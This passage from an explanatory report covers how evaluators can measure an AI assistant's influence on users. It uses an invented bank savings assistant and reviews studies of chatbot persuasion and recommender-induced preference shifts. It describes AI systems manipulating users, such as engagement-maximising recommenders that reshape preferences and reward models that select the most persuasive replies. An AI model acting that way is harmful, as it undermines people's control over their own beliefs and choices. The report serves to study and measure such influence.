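The first experiment tested 15 combinations of model and instructions, and the second tested eight persuasion strategies. A condition's effect on support had almost no correlation with its effect on signing (0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Instructions to give people information about the issue were among the best at changing attitudes. In the first experiment, they raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but were no better at producing signatures. In the second, they produced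 the smallest rise in signing, 16.2 points. The largest rise, 23.7 points, came from a strategy that let the model mix all the techniques.

This limits the use of information density as an output score, because the earlier political experiments that supported it measured opinions. A developer that used the density of factual claims to predict signatures could easily rank its models in the wrong order.

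Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that changing minds and getting people to act are different tasks. In exploratory analyses, attitudes moved mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who already did. A robustness check suggested that this pattern was not explained by a ceiling effect, in which strong supporters have little room to become more supportive. In the invented bank, a saver who has always liked the high-risk fund might move her money into it after a chat. An attitude scale would miss the chat's effect on her behavior because her attitude hasn't changed.

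The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. With only eight conditions, a measured correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about -0.6 to 0.8. The strategies also differed little in their effect on signing, so any relationship would be hard to detect. The correlations compare conditions rather than individuals, so they don't show that people who changed their minds were no more likely to sign. The information strategy's poor result is stronger evidence, because the researchers planned that comparison in advance for the second experiment.

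Real stakes can also be too small to mean much. Participants in the first experiment gave the petition's sponsor an average of 8p more from a bonus of between 50p and £4. They could also click up to 100 times to earn money for it, and the conversation added 2.3 clicks, but this effect was no longer significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded. The researchers describe the actions as relatively undemanding and note that they paid people to take part in the conversation. Knowing what someone did also doesn't explain why they did it, so the bank still needs the imaginary funds to interpret its customers' actions.

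### Later behaviour and the timing of follow-ups

The bank's records will eventually show whether customers moved their savings. This outcome matters most to their finances, and measuring it doesn't require asking them anything. But it takes time to appear, and other events affect it. A customer may intend to move her money and forget, or lose her job and spend it.

An evaluator should schedule follow-ups for when the effect could have faded or grown, or when the user could have had a chance to act on it. Excitement about a fund may be gone in a week, although some political persuasion by chatbots has lasted a month. An assistant with a memory may have more influence after the tenth conversation than after the first. A customer with no spare money can't act until payday. For the savings assistant, sensible times would be the same day, one week later, after the next payday and after the first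 quarterly statement.

The bank needs to measure both groups on the same dates. If it surveyed customers whenever they moved money, it would hear from the assistant's users more often, because the assistant encourages moving money, and the page readers who did reply would be an unusually active minority. Dropout can distort the comparison in the same way if people who regret following the assistant stop answering. Account records help with both problems and, unlike surveys, don't remind customers of the trial.

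### Satisfaction and self-reported influence

Two experiments from 2026 suggest that asking people whether the AI influenced them and relying on satisfaction scores are not safe substitutes for measuring changes in what they believe and want. Both would be much cheaper, and many companies already collect satisfaction scores.

The first, *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026), had 1,000 UK adults discuss a topic such as space exploration or taxes on the rich with an AI for three to five minutes. The researchers assigned the AI a side at random and measured participants' opinions before and after the conversation. Participants found the AI more persuasive, trustworthy and satisfying to talk to when it shared their opinion, but their opinions moved more when it didn't.

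Part of this gap probably arises because people who already agree with the AI have less room to move towards it. Only 3% of participants had reached the end of the scale, so a strict ceiling can't explain the result, but people near the end also have little room to move. In the investment experiment, participants who began further from the AI's ranking moved further towards it, but the pattern disappeared when Rahman and colleagues divided each person's movement by the distance available. Random variation in answers could also add to the gap. A person whose first answer happens to be extreme will tend to give a milder one the second time, which looks like movement towards an AI that disagreed with her. Eder and colleagues had no group that answered twice without talking to an AI, so they can't rule this out.

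Even so, a company that looked for influence in the conversations its users rated most persuasive would mainly be studying conversations in which the AI agreed with them.

In the investment experiment, ratings of the AI failed in a different way. Personal details made people more likely to change their rankings, but the researchers detected no change in seven ratings of the AI, including its trustworthiness, its intelligence and the quality of its responses. They showed that six of the seven had changed by less than 0.4 standard deviations, a limit they chose after collecting the data. That limit is larger than the invented assistant's whole effect of 0.3, so the ratings could still have changed slightly. Even so, a team tracking only those ratings would not have noticed that the AI had become more influential.

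Only the eighth rating, of how far the AI had influenced participants' decisions, was higher when the AI used their personal details, averaging 5.20 out of 7 compared with 4.46 when it didn't. So self-reports of influence have some value. This question may have worked better than the one about persuasiveness because it asks people to think about what changed in their own decision, whereas they can call an argument persuasive because they already agreed with it.

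But to answer it accurately, they would need to know what they would have decided without the AI, and nobody can observe that. Their answers can also predict one outcome but not another. In the petition experiments, conditions in which people said they had learned more also had larger effects on attitudes (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85), but the same reports didn't predict signing at all. Many of the Italian participants studied by Carrillo and colleagues reported a fair amount of opinion change while remaining strongly convinced of their initial arguments.

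Satisfaction can therefore rise where influence is smaller, as it did when the AI agreed with people, or stay flat while influence grows. It is worth measuring to learn whether people like the product, but a bank couldn't use it as evidence that its assistant doesn't influence customers' decisions.

### Asking again after the consequences

Another weakness of same-day ratings is that the user hasn't yet acted on the advice. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose collecting a second rating after something relevant to the answer has happened in the user's life. They built a browser extension, BITE, that asks users to rate a chatbot conversation if it is about one of nine topics, such as travel or shopping. If the user later opens an email on the same topic with similar wording, such as a booking confirmation, BITE shows the old conversation and asks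 for a new rating.

Eight people used it for two weeks and produced 71 pairs of ratings, with the two ratings in each pair an average of 44 hours apart. Trust changed in 40 of the pairs and fell in 32 of those. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy based on ChatGPT's description, then learned that the policy had been repealed, which a rating given on the day could not have reflected.

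This is weak evidence about users in general. Trust was the only one of five ratings to change significantly (p = 0.045), and five independent tests would produce at least one such result roughly one time in five even if nothing had changed. More than two thirds of the captured conversations were about homework. An email is also only a hint that the person has acted. The researchers acknowledge that hindsight may affect the second rating and that the prompts may make people more critical. One participant did say that the repeated questions had made her more aware of how readily the chatbot agreed with her.

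The idea is still useful for decisions whose results take time to appear. The invented bank could wait for the first quarterly statement and ask customers whether they would divide their savings the same way again. That would test Owen's belief that he can shrug off a bad year. The bank should ask the page readers on the same date, because a rising market makes nearly everyone content with their choices. Even then, the market would skew the comparison, because the assistant's users hold more of the high-risk fund and good or bad returns will affect their satisfaction more. The bank could also ask whether the decision was sensible given what customers knew at the time, which gives some protection against judging it by luck.

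Owen's later endorsement of his choice doesn't settle whether the assistant's influence was acceptable. If the assistant gave him his taste for risk, he may endorse the choice because of that taste. How much his endorsement counts then depends on what one takes to be his unaltered preference.

### A minimum set of outcomes

For the savings assistant, the following set would cover the main gaps without a long survey.

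| Outcome | What the invented bank records | When |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | The return customers expect from each fund | Same day |
| Stated preference | The share they would put in the bank's high-risk fund | Same day and one week later |
| Preference with the facts fixed | The share they would put in the imaginary risky fund | Same day and one week later |
| Choice with real stakes | How they divide £20 of the bank's money, which they keep, between the two funds | Same day |
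| Later behaviour | The share of their actual savings in the high-risk fund, from account records | After the next payday and after the first quarterly statement |
| Later judgement | Whether they would make the same choice again | After the first quarterly statement |

When there is no decision to observe, as with a chatbot that discusses politics, the evaluator can replace the stated preference with an attitude question and use a petition or donation to provide real stakes. If the budget covers only some of these outcomes, the evaluator should keep the one that matches the claim and at least one with real stakes for the participant. The bank should also name its main outcome before the trial, because one of the six may well change by chance. For a claim about the assistant's effect on customers' savings, the main outcome is the account record.

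## Choosing what to compare the change with

The bank can learn little from a customer's answer after three months with the savings assistant until it compares that answer with another number. In a second invented trial, with new customers and figures, the bank randomly assigns customers to three groups. One group uses the assistant, one has the page of facts about the two funds, and one gets no tool from the bank. At the start, customers in each group would put an average of 40% of their savings in the high-risk fund. Three months later, the average is 52% with the assistant, 45% with the page and 43% with no tool.

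The shift is 12, 9 or 7 points, depending on the baseline, which is what an evaluator compares a user's change with.

| Baseline in the invented trial | Average | Shift with the assistant | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same customers at the start | 40 | 12 points | How far have these customers moved? |
| No tool from the bank | 43 | 9 points | What difference does offering the assistant make? |
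| The page of facts | 45 | 7 points | What does the assistant add to plain information? |

From the same data, the bank's marketing department could report 7 points and a consumer group 12, and neither would be lying. The bank should therefore name its main baseline before the trial and publish all the averages. (To isolate a preference shift, the bank would make the same comparisons with its question about imaginary funds.)

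### Why before and after is not enough

Customers with no tool moved 3 points. Perhaps the stock market rose, or the opening survey affected their later answers. The assistant's users lived through the same three months and answered the same survey, so about 3 of their 12 points would probably have happened anyway.

People also change their answers when no AI is trying to persuade them. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each session had 60 such pairs, and six of them came up twice in every session, with the details shuffled so that participants wouldn't recognise them. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to the same pair changed about 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs.

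Random changes like these tend to cancel out in an average, because some people move up and others move down, but they all add to a count of people who changed their minds. If the invented bank found that 15% of the assistant's users had switched their preferred fund, it would need to know what share of customers with no tool had switched.

Some of the instability wasn't random. Keswani and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each participant's choices in each session, and a participant's models matched less closely the further apart the sessions were. Some participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients, which could be a deliberate simplification or just fatigue. A longer trial therefore gives people more time to change for reasons unrelated to the system, which makes a comparison group more necessary.

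The before-and-after figure is still useful. If the high-risk fund falls, customers lose money on everything they hold in it, whatever led them to buy it, so a bank worried about its customers' total exposure to risk needs the 12-point figure as well as the 9-point one.

### What each comparison leaves out

The no-tool group comes closest to the everyday meaning of influence. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, define influence relative to a policy of inaction, where a policy is a system's rule for choosing what to do. A system influences a person if the paths her preferences might take with it differ in likelihood from the paths they might take if it did nothing. (Their model covers beliefs and emotions too, so an evaluator still has to separate those from wants.)

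Comparing the assistant with "nothing" is hard in practice, because customers without it can still consult another chatbot, a newspaper or a relative. If half of them use another chatbot, the 9 points measure what this assistant adds when other chatbots are available. That may be what the bank needs to know, but it isn't the effect of AI on savers. The bank should at least ask the no-tool group where they went for advice.

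A comparison group can also differ from the treatment group in the wrong respect. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports experiments in which people who shared their emotions with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. It also reports a month-long study, run in collaboration with OpenAI to find out whether such a shift lasts, that randomly assigned participants to talk to an AI about personal matters, impersonal matters or whatever they liked. Comparing those groups shows whether the topic makes a difference. But if a month of daily conversation made everyone keener on AI regardless of topic, the three groups would look alike, and detecting the change would require a group that didn't talk to an AI.

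Comparing the assistant with a neutral page of information helps separate its effect from that of learning basic facts. Customers with no tool may not know those facts, so the 9-point shift includes the effect of learning them. The page supplies them, and the remaining 7 points come from whatever else the assistant does, which could be manipulation or a patient answer to a question the page doesn't cover. A neutral page is also hard to write. The high-risk fund may look good over ten years of returns but reckless over the last two, and if the page is biased in the same direction as the assistant, the assistant's effect will seem smaller.

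Some researchers who study recommender systems, which choose the videos, articles or products that people see, use a random recommender as the baseline. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, would ideally know how someone's preferences would develop if she could see everything on offer and had full control over the person she became. Because nobody can collect that data, they show users random selections instead, which at least removes the system's power to choose, and treat the resulting changes as natural preference shifts.

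Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, consider the idea promising but its execution lacking. A simulation in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) gives good reason to doubt that a random recommender leaves preferences in their natural state. The simulated users were assumed to become more interested in whatever topics they saw, so their preferences drifted even when the system picked topics at random. If real people also grow fond of what is familiar, a random recommender changes them too. It's also unclear what the equivalent would be for a chatbot. The bank could have its assistant favour one fund or the other at random, but a customer who argues with a randomly chosen advocate isn't really in her natural state either.

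For a company that updates its product often, the easiest baseline is the previous version of the system. Comparing the two shows whether the update made a difference, but not how much the system was already influencing users. Suppose the invented bank approves any update that raises the high-risk share by less than 3 points compared with the version before. Five updates that each add 2 points would all pass, even though together they would add 10. Keeping one early version, or a small group with no tool, as a permanent comparison would reveal the cumulative increase.

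The last possible comparison is with what the user would endorse on reflection. The bank can't observe this directly, as it can the other comparison groups. It could approximate it by giving some of the assistant's users the full facts, the best case for each fund and a week to think, then asking again how they would divide their savings. If their answers fell from 52 towards 43, much of the shift would have disappeared on reflection. But someone has to choose the facts and arguments, and studying them for a week also influences users' answers.

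The baseline to use first usually depends on the decision the bank is making. If the bank is deciding whether to launch the assistant at all, it should compare the assistant with no tool. If the assistant would replace the page, the bank should compare it with the page. For an update, the bank needs to compare the new version with both the previous version and the permanent comparison group. Reflection helps the bank judge whether a shift is acceptable, so the bank needs it in addition to one of the other baselines.

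### Estimating natural shifts from past choices

All these comparisons require people to use the system before anyone knows what it does to them. Carroll and colleagues try to estimate the shifts beforehand, from records of how people used earlier systems. Their method, for recommenders, works as follows:

1. Collect records of the lists that users saw and the item that each user chose from each list.
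2. Assume a rule that connects preferences to choices. In their version, a person is more likely to choose an item the more she values it, but sometimes chooses something else.
3. Train a model to predict a user's next preferences from her history. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the training uses the rule as a check: the predicted preferences have to make the choice she actually made likely.
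4. Simulate a new recommender. It offers a list, the model chooses as the user might, the choice becomes part of her history, and the cycle repeats. Many runs show how her preferences could develop.
5. Name some "safe shifts", meaning changes that the evaluator is prepared to trust. The paper uses two, no change from the user's initial preferences and the natural shifts under a random recommender.
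6. Measure how far the simulated preferences depart from the safe ones.

The last step uses this formula:

*distance = sum over time of (value of the chosen item under the induced preferences − value of the same item under the safe preferences)*

In symbols, D = Σₜ E[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·vₜ], where xₜ is a list of numbers describing the item chosen at time t, uₜ is a matching list for the preferences the system has induced, and vₜ is the list for the safe preferences at that time. Multiplying each number in xₜ by its match in a preference list and adding the results gives the item's value to a user with those preferences. E is the average over simulated runs.

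Suppose the invented assistant offers a customer a few articles each week, and each week she opens one about the high-risk fund.

| Week | Value under induced preferences | Value under natural preferences | Difference | Value under initial preferences | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
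| Total | | | 0.65 | | 0.8 |

Her interest in such articles would have grown from 0.5 to 0.6 without the assistant. The distance is 0.65 from the natural baseline, which allows for this growth, and 0.8 from the fixed baseline, which counts all growth as a departure. The 0.15 difference comes from the growth that would have happened anyway.

Carroll and colleagues tested the method only on simulated users, because checking it requires knowing people's true preferences. The simulated users' preferences changed according to an economic theory in which people drift towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. The researchers compared recommenders that maximise engagement at the next step with ones that maximise it over the long term. To some versions, they added a penalty term that favoured choices the user would also have valued under her initial and natural preferences. The table gives totals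 per simulated user, and its last column is calculated by subtraction.

| Simulated recommender | Value of choices under induced preferences | Under initial preferences | Under natural preferences | Distance from natural shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-step, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 3.70 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 8.58 |
| Next-step, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 3.10 |
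| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 0.71 |

Without the penalty, the long-term recommender produced the most engagement and changed users' preferences the most. It moved users toward similar preferences, and they chose things they would have disliked if their preferences had developed naturally. Adding the penalty reduced engagement by about 30% and kept users' preferences close to how they would have developed naturally.

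This shows that the penalty can work when users behave as the simulation assumes. It's weaker evidence that the penalty produces good recommendations, since the researchers trained the penalised systems on the same measures they used to judge them. They also designed the simulated world so that a long-term recommender would benefit from shifting preferences.

The figures in the table were calculated from the simulation's true rules, and no company would know the equivalent rules for its customers. When the researchers used their learned model of users instead, the long-term recommender without a penalty appeared to be only 3.53 from the natural path, less than half the true 8.58, though it still ranked worse than the penalised version. An evaluator could therefore trust such a model more for comparing two systems than for estimating the size of either one's effect.

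The assumed rule linking preferences to choices is a serious weakness. A saver may open every article about the high-risk fund because she is worried about it, and the rule would count her worry as liking. When Carroll and colleagues tried one incorrect rule, their estimates remained close to the best possible. They also found that a poor rule predicts choices less well, so an evaluator has some warning. But a rule could predict clicks accurately and still count worry as liking.

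The formula also ignores items that the user never chooses. The assistant might make a customer despise ordinary savings accounts while her liking for the high-risk fund stays at 0.5. If she only opens articles about the fund, every difference is zero and so is the distance, even though her preferences have changed a great deal.

Despite its name, the distance can be negative. For the penalised long-term recommender, users' choices were worth 6.21 under their initial preferences and 5.28 under their induced ones, so the distance from the initial preferences is −0.93. This means users came to value their choices less than they would have initially. An evaluator who looked only for high scores would miss this kind of shift. A negative distance in one week could also cancel a positive one in another.

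Another problem is that users' records begin after earlier systems have influenced the users. Carroll and colleagues propose a second model that works backwards from a user's later choices to her initial preferences, then simulates her history with a different recommender. This would help a company estimate what its customers might have been like without last year's product, though the estimate depends even more heavily on the assumed rule.

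### When natural change is bad and induced change is good

Even if the bank solved all these measurement problems and knew exactly how Owen, the invented novice who came to enjoy risk, would have developed without the assistant, it still wouldn't know whether the assistant had wronged him. People may develop a gambling habit or learn to despise their neighbours without any assistant's influence. Others use a tutor or a therapist, human or artificial, because they want to change.

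Carroll and colleagues show in their 2024 paper how little the structure of a preference change reveals about whether the change is good. In one example, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob now never wants to see conspiracy content, but if the AI converted him, he would always want to see it. Most people side with the present Bob. But if we replaced the conspiracies with piano lessons that Bob dreads now and would love after a year, and kept every number the same, many people would side with the later Bob, so we can't tell from the numbers alone which Bob is right.

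Using a person's initial preferences as the standard doesn't avoid the difficulty. If a therapy chatbot served only the wishes its user had at the start, it might encourage an unhealthy way of thinking that he would otherwise have come to question. Serving an initial preference may even change the user into someone who wishes the assistant hadn't served it. In an example that the 2024 paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if he became one he would hate it.

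One cautious response is to allow only influence that the person would accept under any preferences they might come to have. Carroll and colleagues call a system unambiguously desirable if its overall results are at least as good as those of doing nothing, judged by each of the person's possible sets of preferences. Teaching Owen to spot a hidden fee would probably pass, because cautious Owen and bold Owen both dislike hidden fees. Making him bolder would fail if cautious Owen objected. The test protects people well, but it may leave the system with nothing to do, since in Bob's case only inaction passes.

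Farquhar and colleagues describe preferences as potentially "delicate", meaning both subtle (it's hard to say which ones would be good) and manipulable (deliberate action can easily do harm). Their example is political beliefs. They would rather remove a system's incentive to shift people's beliefs than specify which beliefs people ought to have. To do this, they train the system as if the delicate preferences followed a natural course, which requires choosing a baseline. The baseline can come from simulating a trusted default policy, from a general rule about how people change, or from holding the person fixed at her starting point.

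The approach is safe only if the delicate thing is also stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to damage it. The paper compares this to a puzzle box, which opens easily for someone who presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. If the content that most interests a user also happens to radicalise him, his politics aren't stable, and a system without the goal of influencing him could still do so. So evaluators still need to measure the effects of a well-designed system, and someone still has to decide which of the measured changes are acceptable.

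### What people want to want

Priya, another invented customer, once gambled away her savings and dreads becoming fond of risk again. Owen has always wished he were less timid with money. The assistant makes them both like risk more, by the same amount. The measured shift is the same for both whichever baseline is used, but only Owen welcomes it.

Ashton and Franklin think that this difference should decide the matter. Their argument, put step by step, is:

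1. A system can cause a change that the user wanted, or one that she didn't.
2. The two changes can be identical in size, direction and cause.
3. So measuring what the system caused can't distinguish a welcome change from an unwelcome one.
4. What does distinguish them is the user's meta-preferences, her preferences about her own preferences.

Someone who enjoys a film but wishes he didn't has a meta-preference, which is a preference about his own preferences. Ashton and Franklin give another example: one of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them. People also care about how their preferences change, and Ashton and Franklin call this having "preference-change preferences", a term they take from *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022). Owen may be glad if learning how markets recover from a crash makes him bolder, but resent it if the assistant's flattery does.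 Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could warn users how an item might change them and ask for consent, much as film classifications warn viewers about a film's content.

But the system could change the meta-preferences too. It might first convince Priya that her fear of risk is a weakness to overcome, and then make her fonder of risk. By the end she would approve of both steps. Ashton and Franklin admit that this is possible and that nobody knows how easy it would be.

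They offer a partial defence: meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. A fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch, but it won't change her wish to be healthy. But as Farquhar and colleagues' distinction between stable and manipulable implies, a stable wish may still be open to manipulation. Her wish to be healthy might change if a system talked to her every evening and learned which arguments she finds hard to resist. Evidence that meta-preferences seldom drift in ordinary life doesn't show how well they withstand deliberate pressure.

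Another reply is to record people's meta-preferences before they use the system and judge the system against those. This would protect Priya, but it would never let her later meta-preferences override her earlier ones. Ashton and Franklin mention that a chronic illness can change what a person wants to want, and few people would call that change illegitimate. Appealing to what people want to want to want doesn't solve the problem, because a system could influence that too.

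Kanwal and Tran (2026) respond in *Constructive Alignment*, a workshop paper without experiments, by proposing several tests at once. They treat preferences as layered, from passing urges to lasting values, and as formed through interaction. A system may influence preferences within five limits, which the paper also calls meta-preferences. It should not set a user's urges against her deeper values, should leave her with a life she endorses looking back, should keep its influence within bounds, should not make her factual beliefs less accurate, and should keep her options open when what she wants is unclear.

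Each test can detect problems that another misses. A system that had won Priya over completely would pass the test of endorsement, because she would approve of the change, as Owen later approved of his choice. It would be less likely to stay within the limit on total influence, or to pass the test of factual accuracy if it had won her over with false claims about the fund.

The limit on influence also depends on a baseline. Kanwal and Tran measure the gap between a user's expected preferences with the system and those expected under a reference policy. They cap both the gap at each point in time and the sum of the gaps. In the second savings trial, suppose the monthly averages were 44, 48 and 52 with the assistant and 41, 42 and 43 with no tool. If the share is a rough stand-in for preferences, the gaps are 3, 6 and 9, which add up to 18. The assistant would stay within a total cap of 20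 but exceed a monthly cap of 8 in the third month.

The cap at each point is meant to restrain rapid change, but as written it restrains large gaps. A system that moved someone 8 points overnight would satisfy a cap of 8, but one that moved her 9 points over ten years would not. A limit on how much the gap grows each month would match the intention better.

The choice of reference policy is deliberately left open. Minimal intervention may suit some products, while a human tutor may be a fairer comparison for an educational one. Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline of no intervention fails where people's existing path involves addiction, discrimination or violence. But if evaluators may choose a better path as the baseline, they have to defend their view of what is better, and a company could choose a baseline that makes its own influence look small.

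Measurement can help resolve some of the dispute over meta-preferences. The invented bank could ask everyone before the trial, and again at the end, whether they would like to become more comfortable with financial risk. Suppose 30% of each group say yes at the start, and three months later 45% of the assistant's users say yes, compared with 31% of those with no tool. The 14-point difference would be evidence that the assistant had changed what people wanted to want. The bank could then no longer treat customers' approval at the end as independent support for the shift, and would have to give more weight to what each customer had said beforehand, though some may have changed their minds for good reasons.

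## Running controlled experiments that vary both system and user

The invented bank is deciding whether its savings assistant should remember earlier conversations. It suspects that memory will make the assistant more influential, but mainly with novices, who have less experience to check the assistant's claims against. To test this, it needs a factorial design, an experiment that covers every combination of the features under study. There are four combinations here, because memory can be on or off and a customer can be a novice or an experienced saver. The page of facts about the two funds is the comparison for both kinds of customer.

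### Setting up the trial

The bank can set up the trial as follows:

1. List the configuration's features, from the model's version to the kinds of customer who use it.
2. Choose the few features most likely to change the effect, and hold the rest constant. Every feature with two settings doubles the number of combinations, so two features give 4 and five give 32.
3. Assign the system's features at random, separately for each kind of user. Novices then divide evenly between memory on, memory off and the page, and so do experienced savers.
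4. Recruit enough of each kind of user to measure the effect on them separately. If only 20% of the bank's customers are novices, novices should still make up about half of the participants. The bank can correct for this when it reports an average for all customers.
5. Preregister the trial, which means publishing the plan before collecting data. The plan should name the main outcome, the baseline, the definition of a novice, the rules for excluding people and the interaction that the bank expects. Without a plan, a team can divide customers by age, income, region and so on until one group seems to respond differently. About one in 20 such comparisons will look significant even if all the groups respond alike.
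6. Estimate the interaction effect itself, meaning the difference between memory's effect on novices and its effect on experienced savers, and give a confidence interval for it.

The bank can randomly assign which customers get the memory, but it can't randomly assign who is a novice. If memory has more influence on novices, the cause may be their inexperience, or it may be that they are younger, have less money or chat for longer. The cause doesn't matter much if the bank only wants to know whom to protect, but it matters a great deal if the bank plans to teach novices about funds, because lessons will protect them only if inexperience is the cause. The bank could check by giving a random half of the novices a short course before they use the assistant.

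### The same software with a different average

In a third invented trial, with new customers and figures, the bank finds these increases in the high-risk share compared with the page of facts.

| Invented trial | Memory off | Memory on | Effect of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 5 points | 15 points | 10 points |
| Experienced savers | 5 points | 5 points | 0 points |

Memory adds 10 points for novices and nothing for experienced savers, so the interaction effect is 10 − 0 = 10 points. The average effect of the assistant depends on who uses it:

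*average effect = share of novices × effect on novices + share of experienced savers × effect on experienced savers*

If 20% of users are novices, the assistant with memory raises the high-risk share by 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 5 = 7 points. If the bank then advertises to first-time investors and novices grow to 60% of users, the average effect becomes 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 points, even though the software hasn't changed. With memory off, the average effect would be 5 points in both cases. Because the 7-point average applies only to the original mix of users, the bank should also publish the effect on each group.

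Analysts usually estimate interactions with a regression, a formula fitted to the data. For the assistant's users it would be:

*expected high-risk share = a + b × memory + c × novice + d × memory × novice*

Memory is 1 when on and 0 when off, and novice is 1 for novices and 0 for everyone else. Suppose experienced savers average 47 with or without memory, while novices average 43 without it and 53 with it. Then a is 47, b is 0, c is −4, and d, the interaction effect, is 10.

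### Why an interaction needs a larger sample

To find the average effect of memory, the bank compares two averages, each from half of the assistant's users. To find the interaction, it has to compare four averages, each from a quarter of the users, and every one brings its own chance error. With N users in equal groups and a standard deviation of σ within each group, the standard errors (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) are:

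*average effect of memory: 2σ/√N*

*interaction effect: 4σ/√N*

The interaction estimate is therefore twice as uncertain. Uncertainty shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so the bank needs four times as many people to measure an interaction as precisely as an average.

The number of users needed also depends on the size of the interaction. The table shows three hypothetical cases in which memory has the same average effect. For each, it gives the number of users needed for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, assuming a standard deviation of 20.

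| Effect of memory on novices | On experienced savers | Average effect | Interaction effect | Users needed to detect the average | Users needed to detect the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 500 | 500 |
| 7.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 5 | 500 | 2,000 |
| 6.25 | 3.75 | 5 | 2.5 | 500 | 8,000 |

The top row shows the bank's result, which is unusually easy to detect because memory has no effect on one group. Smaller differences between groups are more plausible in most settings, and a trial just big enough to detect the average effect will usually miss them. Recruiting customers as they come would make these differences even harder to detect. With 20% novices instead of 50%, detecting even the large interaction in the top row would take about 780 users.

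Teams short of participants sometimes test each group separately and compare which results are statistically significant. Suppose memory raises novices' share by 6 points, with a confidence interval of 1 to 11, and experienced savers' share by 4, with an interval of −1 to 9. The difference between these effects is 2 points, with an interval of about −5 to 9, so the data are compatible with no difference between the groups. It would therefore be a mistake to report that memory affects only novices, even though only their result is statistically significant.

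### Changing the system

The largest experiments on system features concern politics. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had UK adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, which argued for a set position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

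In one part of the study, a factorial experiment tested two ways of training a model to persuade. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate examples from the 9,000 most persuasive conversations in an earlier experiment. The other method added a reward model, which predicts how far a reply will change the user's mind. At each turn the system wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. The researchers tested a small and a large version of the open model Llama 3.1 with neither method, each method alone, and both together. The reward model added 2.3 points to a persuasive effect of 7.3. Fine-tuning added 0.3 points, which could be chance, and the researchers found no significant interaction between the two methods.

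The same reward method did much less for models that companies had already trained extensively, adding 0.6 points to an average effect of 9.8. The researchers suggest that these models' replies vary less, so the reward model has fewer distinct options to choose from. An evaluator who had tested the method only on GPT-4o would have underestimated its effect on a small model that anyone can download.

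Across all the models, using ten times as much computing power in training was associated with a 1.6-point larger effect. The effects of two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Models told to focus on facts and evidence had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be persuasive. Giving the model personal information about the user added only 0.4 points on average.

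The small effect of personal information is relevant to the bank's decision about memory. Tailoring messages to people relies on the assumption that different groups respond differently to the same message, as Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. Hackenburg and colleagues take their result as support for theories in which people differ only a little in how they respond. But personal details made a large difference in the investment experiment by Rahman and colleagues, whose task was much closer to the bank's, so the bank shouldn't assume from the political result that memory is harmless.

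The political experiments also compared conversation with written arguments. Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model, and the advantage was 52% for GPT-4.5. The Hebrew-language study with 200 participants found no advantage, but it was far smaller and could easily have missed one.

#### When an instruction works on one model and fails on another

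Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, borrowed the instruction to use facts and evidence and tested it on newer models. In the first of two experiments, 12,988 participants considered either lower college fees for illegal immigrants or a $15 minimum wage. Participants in the chatbot groups talked to one of four models, which was instructed either to use facts and evidence or simply to persuade. The table shows the rise in the percentage of people who held the view the model argued for, relative to a group that saw nothing political.

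| Model | Plain instruction | Information instruction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 | +0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 | +1.8 |
| Grok 4 | 14.8 | 15.6 | +0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 | −4.4 |

The instruction seems to have no effect when averaged over the models, but it made GPT-4.1 clearly less persuasive. The rises for the other three are small enough to be chance, so this experiment is better evidence that the instruction can backfire than that it helps Claude or Grok. Applying one model's result to another could get even the direction of the effect wrong.

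The experiment also compared the chatbots with a real form of campaigning, a video of a human advocate. On immigration, the chatbots raised support by 20.3 percentage points and the video raised it by 13.5. But the two differed in several ways, including length. The video lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while a typical chatbot wrote 614 words over seven turns, so the result doesn't show whether the chatbots made better arguments or just more of them. The minimum-wage comparison is weaker because a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page. The researchers used a figure from an earlier study, adjusted for differences between the participants.

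#### Slowing the AI down

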